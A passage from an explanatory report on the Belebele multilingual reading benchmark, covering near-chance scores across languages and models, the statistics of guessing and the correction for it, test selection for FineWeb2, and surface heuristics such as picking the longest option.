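Most of Clef's advantage disappears when the untuned model answers by letter. Brier skill also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so accuracy did not necessarily fall as much under text scoring as the table's scores did. Decision-1 was clearly more accurate than its Qwen model in 90 of the 106 languages under text scoring and in 72 under letter scoring. The extra tuning therefore helps, but less than the headline gains suggest.

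The gains were also larger in languages with little text on the web. On Belebele, the three main tuned models gained 7 to 9 points more in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu than in English, German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. But averaged over Belebele and four other datasets, tuning removed a similar share of the Qwen models' errors in both groups. A model that starts with more errors has more to gain, so the larger gains in Swahili or Urdu need not mean that tuning taught it anything about those languages.

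### Practice at the task and knowledge of the language

Fine-tuning on thousands of questions gives a model far more practice at the task than a few examples in the prompt, and that practice can carry over from one language to another. After tuning on English questions only, XLM-V scored 53.1% in Amharic, so it must have combined what it learned from those questions with the Amharic it had picked up in pretraining.

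Tuning on translated questions raised the three small models' averages by another 4 to 5 points, compared with about 2 points in English. XLM-V's Amharic score rose to 61.6%. These gains don't fully isolate the effect of training in the test language, because the translated training set was also larger, with 650,000 questions instead of 67,500.

Fine-tuning in English helps some other small models much less. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) fine-tuned models from two older families, BLOOM and OPT, in English and then tested them in other languages. The Belebele tests covered ten languages, including French, Portuguese, Japanese and Turkish. BLOOM averaged 29.5% with 560 million parameters and 40.5% with 7.1 billion. Four OPT models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, averaged between 27.7% and 30.1%.

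These models had learned something from fine-tuning. On SIB-200, which asks for the topic of a text and also uses sentences from FLORES-200, the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 61.3% and the largest BLOOM model averaged 77.1%. Guessing among the seven topics would score about 14%. The models could often identify the topic of a text in a foreign language, but they could rarely pick the right answer to a question about a short passage.

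XLM-R has about half a billion parameters, roughly as many as the smallest BLOOM, and scored 67.6% in Japanese and 66.8% in Turkish after English tuning. The two studies tuned their models separately, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough to rule out size as the main reason for BLOOM's low score, since a model this small can do the task in Japanese with suitable pretraining and tuning.

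Belebele has the same 900 questions in every language variant, so a model tuned on a question in Arabic could recall the answer when tested in Hebrew. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) avoids this by splitting the questions by identifier, with 800 for training in Arabic dialects and the other 100 for testing in any language.

The tests cover three languages related to Arabic (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). If a model improves as much in French as in Hebrew, the gain comes from practice at the task, not from the languages being related. The 2023 results for XLM-V cannot separate these two effects, because the model was tuned on all the target languages at once.

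### Where a language makes the difference

In the detailed 2023 results, the same model's scores can differ considerably between languages. The scores below are for Llama 2 70B with five English examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo without examples, and XLM-V after each kind of tuning.

| Language | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | XLM-V, tuned on English | XLM-V, tuned on translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.9% | 87.7% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
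| French | 86.4% | 83.1% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| Indonesian | 81.4% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Swahili | 39.6% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Zulu | 29.7% | 30.4% | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| Amharic | 27.5% | 28.7% | 53.1% | 61.6% |
| Burmese | 24.1% | 30.3% | 56.6% | 62.2% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 24.9% | 26.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| Shan | 25.6% | error | 26.9% | 25.0% |
| Tibetan | 25.7% | 26.6% | 24.0% | 24.8% |

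Llama 2 70B is the clearest case of a capable model scoring near chance. It got 27.5% in Amharic, but it could do the task, since it answered nine in ten English questions correctly with the same examples and scoring. XLM-V's 61.6% in Amharic shows that the Amharic questions are good enough to answer, so Llama 2's low score came from its poor Amharic.

Scores in Tibetan and Shan are harder to interpret, because hardly any model did better than guessing in either language. Bandarkar and colleagues list eleven runs in Tibetan, and ten of them scored between 23.3% and 28.3%. The exception is XLM-R, which scored 36.9% after tuning on translations. InfoXLM was tuned on the same translations and scored 23.3%, so XLM-R's higher score has no obvious cause. If every model is at chance, the scores alone do not show whether the models don't know Tibetan or the Tibetan questions are faulty.

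Scores also depend on the script a language is written in. Belebele has the same Modern Standard Arabic passages and questions in both Arabic script and Latin letters. Llama 2 70B scored 61.7% in Arabic script and 26.8% in Latin letters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 69.3% and 31.1%. Even after tuning on translations, XLM-V scored 70.6% and 31.6%. Someone who knows Arabic and can read Latin letters would find the Latin version odd but could probably still answer the questions. The models' training data presumably contained little Arabic written this way.

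Vocabulary size also affects scores. A model splits text into pieces from a fixed list, and words in a language with few pieces of its own are broken into small fragments. XLM-V has about 900,000 pieces, while XLM-R and InfoXLM have 250,000. Bandarkar and colleagues credit the larger list for XLM-V's lead in small languages, since all three models have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. In Guarani, for example, XLM-V reached 59.6% after tuning on translations, while the other two reached about 41%. But in Tajik, InfoXLM scored 64.3% and the other two less than 40%, so vocabulary size can't explain all the differences.

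As with Llama 1, size helps more recent open models most in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families on AfriMMLU, 500 exam questions that translators put into 16 African languages. Going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5's English accuracy from 55% to 82%, but its African-language average only from 30% to 39%. The best African-language average among the seven models with full results was 40%, from Qwen3-32B, which scored 80% in English.

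These figures are AfriMMLU scores, not Belebele scores. AfriMMLU tests school knowledge as well as reading, and its questions come without a passage. Grimbly also ran Belebele, and accuracy in African languages was higher there for at least some models. Fourteen pairs of a model and an African language reached 50%, and four of those reached 65%.

### Models that stay near chance

Developers have tried to improve results in languages where a model is weak by continuing its pretraining on text in those languages, before any tuning on the task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA-500*, trained Llama 2 7B further on text in 546 languages, mixed with code, books, scientific papers and instruction data. The resulting model was better than the original at translation and commonsense reasoning in many languages. It also improved on reading comprehension, but Ji and colleagues describe its results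 there as still "quasi-random", like those of the other multilingual models they compared it with.

This is less surprising given the Llama 1 results. Llama 1 7B scored 37.3% in English, a language it certainly knew, so a base model of this size and generation faced some obstacle besides language, which more text in Zulu or Khmer would not remove.

The same group repeated the exercise with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*). Two of the four new models were also trained on pairs of translated sentences. On Belebele the new models scored lower on average than the models they were compared with but did better in more languages, so they must have lost more in the languages where they fell behind than they gained elsewhere. Ji and colleagues also note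 that Llama 3, which was originally trained on much more text, was harder to adapt than Llama 2.

Further training can also leave a model unable to take the test. Grimbly tried three models trained for African languages, InkubaLM, Lugha-Llama and AfroLlama-V1, but left them out of the analysis because they scored at or below chance even in English. AfroLlama-V1 is a retrained version of Llama 3 8B, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B scored 61% on the same English questions. AfroLlama-V1 more likely lost the ability to match its answers to the letters than the ability to understand English.

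Laya, a small typed decision model made for choosing between options, also did poorly on Belebele. In the comparison by Šuppa and Kopčan, it had a Brier skill of −0.167. Its probabilities were worse than an even split over the four options, so it was often confident in a wrong answer.

### Scores in 2026

Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe AI, has the strongest published result with a breakdown by language. Deußer and colleagues tested it in September 2026 on all 122 variants of Belebele, using one fixed template and no solved examples. It scored 97.2% in English, or about 25 mistakes in 900 questions. That is about the same as the score of Belebele's creators and a point above GPT-4's in 2024, so the English part of the benchmark has little room left to separate good models.

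Jev's median score over the 122 variants was 91.1%. It scored at least 90% in 71 variants and below 70% in ten. Among the 2023 runs, InfoXLM tuned on translations reached 70% in the most variants, 45. Jev scored lowest on Nigerian Fulfulde, at 37.4%, which is 12 points above guessing and slightly better than any of the 2023 runs.

Ordinary open models have also improved a lot. On the same questions, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 77.8% and Gemma-4-E4B 68.4%, compared with 86.7% for Jev. Gemma has 8 billion parameters, about as many as Llama-2-chat 7B, which averaged 34.4% in 2023, also without examples. The two tests used different methods to determine a model's answer, but that cannot explain why Gemma scored twice as high.

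Each model's average accuracy combines answers of very different reliability. Deußer and colleagues found that 97.7% of Qwen's answers were right in the half of Belebele where it was most confident, which implies only about 58% in the other half. Jev tended to score higher on Belebele in the languages where it also scored higher on SIB-200, the topic test (a rank correlation of 0.69), which suggests that most of the remaining errors come from weak knowledge of a language.

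Some of Jev's accuracy could come from contamination, since anyone can download Belebele and TypeSafe AI does not disclose its training data. Deußer and colleagues suspect contamination on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where Jev did better on questions that need calculation than on the rest, although it writes out no working. The two open models did worse on the calculation questions. The follow-up tests covered only MMLU and a Chinese exam set, so it is still an open question whether contamination affects Jev's Belebele scores.

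A good English score is a poor predictor of how well a model does in other languages. In November 2026, Šuppa and Kopčan compared ten hosted typed decision models on Belebele. Decision-1 scored highest in English, though its lead was within the margin of error, and it was significantly behind the best model in 37 of the 105 other languages. The largest gap was in Burmese, where its Brier skill was 0.336 and Jev's was 0.814.

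As of 2026, near-chance scores on Belebele come mostly from small or older models, such as OPT in any language but English, and Llama 2 7B and its multilingual derivatives. The strongest models almost never score near chance, but a model that answers 97% of the questions correctly in English can still miss most of them in Fulfulde.

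## What does a score close to 25% show?

Llama 2 70B scored 25.6% on Belebele in Shan, 27.5% in Amharic and 29.7% in Zulu. A model that guessed every answer would average 25% but would rarely score exactly that. To interpret these scores, a tester needs to know how much a guessing model's score varies by chance.

### How far luck goes

The standard error is the typical distance between a guesser's score and its long-run average. For a guesser who is right with probability p on each of n questions, it is

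$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{900}} \approx 0.0144$$

For random guessing on Belebele, the standard error is 1.44 percentage points, or 13 questions. About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of the 25% average, which is between 22.2% and 27.8%. The Shan and Amharic scores are inside this range, and the Zulu score is outside it.

A tester who wants to know only whether a model beats guessing can use a one-sided test, in which only high scores count as evidence against guessing. Only 5% of guessers get more than about 27.4%, or 247 right answers, so the Amharic score just passes.

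But Bandarkar and colleagues tested their models in 122 language variants, and a pure guesser who took all 122 tests would exceed 27.4% on about six of them by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 29.8%, which neither Amharic nor Zulu passes. Zulu's 29.7% is still probably not luck, because only about one guesser in 1,800 would score that high on a single test, the correction is strict, and each Llama score is an average over three runs, which should vary somewhat less than a single run.

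The ten low Tibetan scores are spread about as widely as ten guessers' scores would be. The one exception is XLM-R, whose 36.9% is more than eight standard errors above 25%, too far to be a lucky run of guesses. The model must have picked up something about the Tibetan questions, but we cannot tell from the score whether that was some Tibetan or a pattern in the options.

Luck affects scores much more when a test has fewer questions. Šuppa and Kopčan had about a hundred Belebele questions per language, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points at chance. A model needs 33 right answers out of 100 to pass the one-sided test. Three of their tuned models were all more accurate than the Qwen models they started from in 88 of 106 languages, but the intervals for all three gains excluded zero in only twelve of those languages. The results clearly show an overall improvement but are weak evidence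 for most single languages. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the bell curve, like those above, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The bell curve is a good approximation at 900 questions.

### Two questions on one passage

The formula assumes that answers are independent, which is true for a pure guesser that ignores the passage. But a model that reads a little will probably get both questions on a passage right if it understands the passage, and may well miss both if it doesn't. Its 900 answers then carry less information than 900 independent ones.

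Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrows a remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how far answers on the same passage go together. Belebele's 900 questions sit on 488 passages, so 412 passages have two questions and 76 have one. In that case Miller's formula reduces to

$$SE_{clustered} \approx SE \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{824}{900}\,\rho}$$

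where ρ is the correlation between two answers on the same passage. If ρ is 0.2, the standard error grows by 9%. If the two answers always stand or fall together, it grows by 38%. A model that scores 60% has an interval of about 3.2 points either side when its answers are independent, and 4.4 points in this worst case.

The real figure for Belebele is probably near the low end. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models and found that the standard error rose by only 10% on the high-school part of RACE, which has more than three questions per passage. It tripled on DROP, a reading test with about sixteen questions per passage.

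Averages over languages need more care. Belebele asks each question in 122 languages, which gives 109,800 question-and-language pairs. Treating these pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.13 points at chance. That is far too small for a model that can read, because a question that is easy in French is probably easy in Spanish too. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems translated into only ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one.

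### The correction for guessing

A score of 25% for no knowledge at all is awkward to read, and examiners have long corrected for it. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among all four options on the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

After correcting for guessing, Llama 2 70B's 29.7% in Zulu becomes 6.3%. A model that scores exactly 25% gets a corrected score of zero, but its true accuracy could be as high as 27.8%, which means it could know up to about 4% of the answers.

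Negative marking in school exams also corrects for guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows a scheme from educational testing that deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer on a four-option question, so a random guess scores zero on average. A model that answers every question averages a − (1 − a)/3 per question, which is the formula above in another form. In an exam with negative marking, however, the candidate can also leave a question blank.

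Dataset builders use the correction to combine benchmarks with different chance levels. For example, 60% on a two-option test and 40% on a four-option test both become 20%. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages, rescales every score this way before averaging. One of its small models scored 36.6% on the German version of Belebele, which becomes about 15%.

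They also set every score below chance to zero. This slightly inflates the average score from guessing, because below-chance results no longer offset above-chance ones. A pure guesser on Belebele would average about 0.8% instead of zero. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art, uses the same formula but keeps negative values, which avoids the problem and shows when a model scores far below chance.

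The correction's weakness is that it assumes a model either knows an answer or has no idea. Test-takers often know that one option is wrong without knowing which is right, and language models presumably do too.

### Four ways to score 33.3%

Suppose a model gets 300 of Belebele's 900 questions right. The correction for guessing says that it knows 11.1% of the answers. These four invented models all get that score:

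| What the model does | How it reaches 300 |
|---|---|
| Knows 100 answers and guesses the other 800 | 100 + 200 |
| Rules out one distractor on every question and guesses among the remaining three | 900 ÷ 3 |
| Uses a surface heuristic that singles out an option on 300 questions and is right half the time, and guesses the other 600 | 150 + 150 |
| Writes a readable reply to 600 questions and gets half of them right, while the program marks the other 300 wrong | 300 + 0 |

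The correction is accurate only for the model in the top row. The model that rules out a distractor has understood a little of every passage, the model that uses the heuristic may have understood none, and the model whose replies were unreadable is much better than its score indicates.

A score of exactly 25% is just as ambiguous. A model that always answers A can get it, and so can one that always picks the option whose words appear closest to the question's words in the passage. If the questions are well written, that rule is right about a quarter of the time. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that used only which words occurred in the texts. Its best score was 28%, just above the significance threshold for a single test. Because this was the best of several results, the excess over 25% may be luck.

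Such models can't be told apart by score alone, but their confidence can help if the tester can see their probabilities. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means that the model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The model that knows 100 answers should be most confident in those, which would give about 67%. The model that rules out one distractor on every question is equally unsure throughout, so it should come out near 50%.

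Their results also allow a rough test of the know-or-guess assumption. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 questions per language from a translated version of MMLU. In English it scored 61.2%. If it had known some answers outright and guessed the others, the confidence measure should have been about 89%, but it was 80%. So the model had partial knowledge or was sure of some wrong answers, and in either case the correction for guessing is too simple. In Yoruba it scored 27.4%. The same assumption then predicts 56%, and the measured value was 58%. That is a good fit, but when accuracy is so close to chance, most explanations predict something near 50%.

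A tester can also ask the model to name the options it thinks are wrong. Under elimination scoring, one of the schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*, the model earns the share of distractors it eliminates, or nothing if it eliminates the right answer. The model that knows 100 answers would score about 11% if it skipped the other questions, and the one that rules out a distractor each time would score 33%. *Check The Scoreboard* tried the scheme on 31 models, though not on Belebele, and found that it changed their ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. It also found that Llama 3.1 models hesitate to eliminate options, so a low score can reflect caution. The scheme also requires a model that follows instructions, and many models near chance do not.

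### Finding the cause of a near-chance score

For a score close to 25%, five explanations come up most often, and each predicts something that a tester can look for.

| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model does not know the language | It scores well in English with the same prompt, and its score rises when the questions are translated into English |
| It cannot handle the format | It scores above chance with cloze scoring but not with letters, or improves sharply after practice in some other language |
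| It prefers one letter | That letter makes up most of its answers, and the score moves when the tester reorders the options |
| The program cannot read its replies | The score is well below 22%, and the raw replies contain no usable letter |
| The questions are too hard or faulty | People who know the language and the strongest models also score near chance |

On Belebele, a score close to 25% is often due to a model's weak grasp of the language being tested. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of about 85% to 90% in English, 79% to 88% in French and Spanish, and below 32% in Yoruba. As with Llama 2 70B in Amharic, the English scores show that the models can handle the format, at least when the text is English.

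Bandarkar and colleagues ran a more direct test. They machine-translated the passages, questions and options from 91 languages into English and gave them to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat. Its average score rose from 44.1% to 57.1%, and the share of languages in which it reached 50% rose from 35% to 78%. It did clearly better in the original language only for German and Italian. The model, format and questions stayed the same, so the gain must come from the language. The gain probably understates how much the original languages lowered the scores, because machine translation loses some of the meaning, and the model scored 78.8% on the original English.

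Low scores that seem to show a model doesn't know a language can be partly due to the test format. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B by comparing only the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4, with the instruction in Arabic throughout. The model scored 30% in Amharic, 32% in Maltese and 58% in French, which on its own would suggest that it knew some French and almost no Amharic or Maltese. After fine-tuning on questions in six Arabic dialects, it scored 52% in Amharic, 73% in Maltese and 91% in French.

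The model's average over six languages rose from 45.3% to 78.8% after tuning on Arabic, which cannot have taught it French. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version, gained 22 points on average. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, started at 88.2% and gained only 2.3 points, and Qwen3-8B started at 75.2% and gained nothing. The models that gained most from tuning also gained most, by similar amounts, from writing out their reasoning before answering. The study concludes that tuning and written reasoning fixed the same weakness, a poor grasp of the task format.

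The test had 100 questions per language, so each score is uncertain by several points, though gains of 30 or 40 points are much larger than that. The training questions also came from Belebele, so the model may have learned the habits of Belebele's question writers along with the format. After tuning, French was 39 points ahead of Amharic, compared with 28 before, so poor handling of the format had hidden part of the language gap.

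Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, a report on a search for usable tests in nine languages, describes a similar pattern. Models built for one language, such as Sarvam-2B for Telugu and Typhoon 8B for Thai, did very well when they had to write an answer but often scored close to chance on lettered questions about general knowledge and reasoning. A model has to know Telugu to write good answers in it, so a score near chance on the lettered questions doesn't show that it lacks the language. The report suggests that these models had too little training to understand the lettered format, or that other models gain from having read more English.

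Comparing scores across languages can also reveal problems other than poor knowledge of a language. On the translated MMLU questions, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.1% in Chinese, lower than in Yoruba and well below its 39.9% in Hindi. Chinese is one of the best-represented languages on the web, so the cause is more likely a fault in how the model handled the Chinese prompt than ignorance of Chinese. Mistral 7B scored 1.6% in Hindi and 0.1% in Bengali, far worse than it would have done by guessing or always picking the same letter. Most likely its top-ranked answers were not among the four letters.

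Overly hard questions are the easiest explanation to rule out in English, because Belebele's creators and the best model of 2026 both scored above 97%. In other languages, a strong model's score can also rule this out, as XLM-V's did for Amharic.

### Significant and large are different things

Bandarkar and colleagues write that Llama 1 7B performs "slightly above chance" even in English, where it scored 37.3%. That is wrong if it means the score could be luck. The score is 8.5 standard errors above 25%, and it would still be more than five above if the model always got all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong. The model answered about 111 more questions correctly than a guesser would on average.

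Their wording is fair as a statement about usefulness. Corrected for guessing, the share of known answers is 16%, and a reader who misses nearly two thirds of the questions on four-sentence passages has not understood much. Statistical significance only means that an effect is probably not luck, and with 900 questions a three-point advantage can be significant. Whether the effect is large enough to matter depends on how the model will be used.

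The same paper sets a lower bar elsewhere. It reports that Llama-2-chat scores above 35% in 59 languages and counts this as evidence that the models do "surprisingly well" in many languages. By the first standard, a score of 35% is "slightly above chance". The difference may be reasonable, since Llama-2-chat was trained on very little text in most of those languages, while Llama 1 7B was trained mostly on English. But the two scores are only two points apart, which the descriptions alone don't show.

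### Choosing tests that give a usable signal

People who build training data often work with scores in this range. To compare two versions of a dataset, Penedo and colleagues trained a small model (1.46 billion parameters) on each and checked which scored higher. Models this weak all score near chance on many benchmarks, so the comparison can't show which dataset is better. Before building FineWeb2, the team therefore looked for benchmarks on which small models' scores differ early in training.

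Hugging Face published an early version of this search under the name FineTasks. It covered Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Hugging Face tested 185 candidate tasks on 49 models, using 73,000 GPU hours, and kept 96 of the tasks. The later FineWeb2 paper reports keeping 84 of 197. Both selections used cloze scoring because letter scores stay at chance early in training.

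FineWeb2 requires a task to pass three tests:

- Scores must rise during training. The rank correlation between the training step and the score, averaged over models, has to be at least 0.5.
- Noise must be low. Four models trained on unfiltered web text with different random seeds show how much scores vary by accident, and the average score has to be at least 20 times that variation. Tasks in which the model writes its answer are exempt.
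- Scores must be clearly above chance. The best model's lead over the chance level at the end of training has to be at least three times the noise.

The noise test is not enough without the last test, because it divides the whole score, including the 25% expected from guessing, by the noise. A benchmark on which every model guesses would therefore pass if its scores varied by no more than 1.25 points.

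Penedo and colleagues also measured how well the ranking of models holds from one checkpoint to the next, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. They could not find a reliable cut-off, so they only recorded it. Belebele made the final list in eight of the nine languages, all except Telugu:

| Language | Rise during training (at least 0.5) | Score ÷ noise (at least 20) | Lead over chance ÷ noise (at least 3) | Stability of ranking |
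|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.61 | 58.2 | 14.7 | 0.13 |
| Chinese | 0.51 | 74.3 | 15.4 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.85 | 33.7 | 5.7 | 0.39 |
| Hindi | 0.61 | 66.1 | 6.7 | 0.76 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 62.0 | 19.3 | 0.71 |
| Swahili | 0.44 | 65.3 | 5.4 | not given |
| Thai | 0.63 | 53.9 | 13.7 | 0.66 |
| Turkish | 0.50 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 0.09 |

Swahili is on the list although it misses the first threshold. Arabic and Turkish pass all three, but their model rankings change almost at random between checkpoints. In these two languages, Belebele scores can distinguish a small model from random guessing, but they don't reliably show which of two small models is better, which is what the exercise was meant to show.

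In the six languages for which the paper gives detailed results, models trained on the finished dataset scored between 32.9% and 36.4%, which many people would call near chance. The scores are usable for comparing models because the noise in this setting is smaller than the sampling error worked out above. All the models answer the same 900 questions, so the choice of questions affects them alike and only random variation between training runs remains. But a lead that holds up under repeated training might still shrink on a different set of questions.

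The remaining noise differs by language. In Italian, scores varied by about 0.4 points, and the model trained on FineWeb2 scored 31.9% against 30.5% for the best rival dataset, a small but fairly safe lead. In Vietnamese, scores varied by about 1.5 points, and the four models scored between 32.6% and 34.1% on Belebele, too close to tell which dataset was best.

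## Which surface heuristics can lift a score above chance?

A model that scores 34% on Belebele gets about 80 more questions right than a guesser would, and a surface heuristic alone could account for that lead. A heuristic only helps on questions where it singles out an option, and only if that option is right more than a quarter of the time. Suppose it singles out an option on a share c of the questions and is right on a share p of those, while the model guesses on the rest. Its lead over the 25% from guessing is then

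$$\text{lead} = c\,(p - 0.25)$$

A heuristic that applies to half the questions and is right on 43% of them is enough for a score of 34%.

### Rules a program could run

Most known heuristics fit into a few lines of code that compare words without looking up what they mean. These are the main ones:

- Count how many of each option's words occur in the passage, and choose the option with the most.
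- Find the sentence in the passage that shares the most words with the question, then choose the option that shares the most words with that sentence.
- Choose the option that shares the most words with the question itself.
- Compare each option with the other three and choose the one most like them. This works if the writer made the distractors by altering the right answer. The opposite rule, choosing the odd one out, works if the distractors resemble one another more than they resemble the right answer.
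- Choose the longest option, because a writer often needs extra words to make the right answer strictly true.
- Work out from the question word what type of answer to expect, and choose an option of that type, such as the only date after "when".
- Strike out options with extreme words such as "always" or "never", because a single exception makes them false.

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) gives an example of the type rule. A question asks where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born. A reader has to work out that the author is Leo Strauss and that "he" in "He was born in Germany" means Strauss. A program can take the place name nearest to "born". In a multiple-choice test, the type rule is useless if all four options are places.

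*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) implements five rules of this kind in one short program and runs them on questions about videos. If a rule picks several options equally, the program gives it the expected accuracy of a random choice among them, so a rule that narrows the choice to two options, one of them right, earns half a point. This avoids a problem with the simpler method of always taking the first tied option, which could let a rule gain from an uneven spread of right answers over the four positions.

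For MCTest, Richardson and colleagues used a more elaborate word-matching program. For each option, it pools the option's words with the question's, slides a window of that many words along the story, and records the best match, giving rare words more weight. It then picks the option with the best match. A second version also lowers the score of an option whose words are far from the question's words in the story.

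### The rules on the insect questions

Belebele's two questions on the insect passage illustrate these rules. The correct answers are "hiding spaces" for the question about folding the wings and "life span" for the question about what the passage does not mention. The table shows the answers that some of the rules would give, with ties scored as Piercy and colleagues score them.

| Rule | Wing-folding question | Credit | "Not mentioned" question | Credit |
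|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most words in the passage, exact forms | food supply, finding mates | 0 | food gathering | 0 |
| Most words in the passage, ignoring endings | finding mates | 0 | food gathering, efficiency | 0 |
| Fewest words in the passage, ignoring endings | flight speed | 0 | reproduction, life span | ½ |
| Most words in the question | all four | ¼ | all four | ¼ |
| Most or least like the other options | all four | ¼ | all four | ¼ |
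| Longest, in characters | hiding spaces, finding mates | ½ | food gathering | 0 |
| Shortest, in characters | food supply | 0 | life span | 1 |

On the wing-folding question, "food" and "mates", from two wrong options, both occur in the passage, but "hiding" and "spaces", from the right option, do not, because the passage has "places to hide". Exact word overlap therefore scores both wrong options above the right one. Ignoring word endings matches "hiding" with "hide", but it also matches "finding" with "find", so "finding mates" scores highest with two matches.

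Sentence matching does no better, because the sentence that shares the most words with the question (seven), the one about folding the wings, contains no word from any of the options. A program that also checked the next sentence, and ignored word endings, would find "hide" and choose correctly. If it checked the previous sentence instead, it would find "food" and "mates". The sliding window chooses "finding mates" because one window can cover both "mates" and "fold their wings".

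The second question is more vulnerable. A program could detect the word "not" and look for options that are missing from the passage. Three of the four have no exact match there, but "efficiency" matches "efficiently" if the program ignores word endings, which leaves reproduction and life span. Guessing between those two would be right half the time on average.

Both questions would pass the automatic check that Richardson and colleagues used against giveaway answers in the main MCTest set. The check counts an answer as present in the story if at least half of its words appear there, ignoring very common words and word endings. By that measure, "hiding spaces" and two distractors are present, while "life span" is absent, and the check allows both cases. It doesn't stop a program from choosing an absent option on "not" questions.

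Choosing the shortest option is the only rule in the table that beats 25% on the two questions, but two questions are far too few to support any conclusion.

### What the rules have scored on other tests

Word matching did well on MCTest, although the test's makers had tried to prevent simple matching. *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, the benchmark's own results page, lists the sliding window at 54.3% and 58.3% on the two sets of stories, and at 59.9% and 68.0% with the distance rule added. Those are the highest scores here for rules without training.

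Option length is a weaker cue. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) scored the rule of choosing the longest option on five datasets, two of which have two parts. MCScript and MCScript2.0 contain stories about everyday activities, and DREAM contains dialogues from English exams.

| Test | Chance | Longest option | Corrected for guessing |
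|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, smaller set | 25.0% | 34.6% | 12.8% |
| MCTest, main set | 25.0% | 35.0% | 13.3% |
| RACE, middle school | 25.0% | 29.1% | 5.5% |
| RACE, high school | 25.0% | 29.2% | 5.6% |
| MCScript | 50.0% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| MCScript2.0 | 50.0% | 58.7% | 17.4% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 34.3% | 1.5% |

The heuristic's lead over chance is smallest on the three tests that teachers or examiners wrote. Exam writers presumably know about the heuristic and guard against it, since pupils would soon find it otherwise. On DREAM, the lead is small enough to be luck.

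Surface heuristics beat chance by similar margins on recent benchmarks outside reading comprehension. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, reports that always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, the one with the most words 30.1% and the shortest 25.3%. On six video benchmarks, the best of the five rules that Piercy and colleagues tried scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. They picked the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the scores, so a model that had to choose one rule in advance would gain less.

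The legal study also tested the plausible idea that question writers copy the right answer from a statute and invent the distractors. It searched the statutes for the first twelve tokens of every option. Exactly one option matched on 19.6% of questions, and that option was right 65.1% of the time. The study reports an accuracy of 12.8% for this rule, which counts every other question as wrong. If a model guessed on those questions instead, with four options each, the formula above gives a lead of 0.196 × (0.651 − 0.25), or 7.9 points, for a score of about 33%. That is one of the larger leads here, so the study's conclusion that lexical search helps little depends on leaving out the guesses.

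None of these studies measures how well the common exam advice to avoid extreme wording works. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) examines a related habit, choosing the option that seems most familiar. It estimates how common each option's content is in large text collections and compares right answers with distractors. Language models learn from such collections, so they could pick up familiarity as a cue without any practice on tests.

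### How writers leave cues

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, traced some of these cues to the people who write the questions. They paid 73 online workers to write 1,225 hard four-option questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and logged their time and keystrokes. They then looked for possible signs of low effort, such as copying phrases from the paragraph, asking about its first or last sentence, reusing a question pattern, or entering the right answer first because the writer already has it in mind.

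These signs correlated with the writers' results on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, so they seem to reflect a habit of taking mental shortcuts. Writers who showed more of these signs produced questions that were easier for models that saw only part of the input. Their questions could also more often be answered by matching words with something the paragraph states outright. Malaviya and colleagues could not use simple features, such as the paragraph's difficulty, to predict when a writer would take a shortcut.

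### Belebele's screening

Bandarkar and colleagues built their statistical checks on that study. They measured overlap in sequences of one, two, three and four words, and compared right answers with wrong ones on six features:

1. Overlap between the option and the passage.
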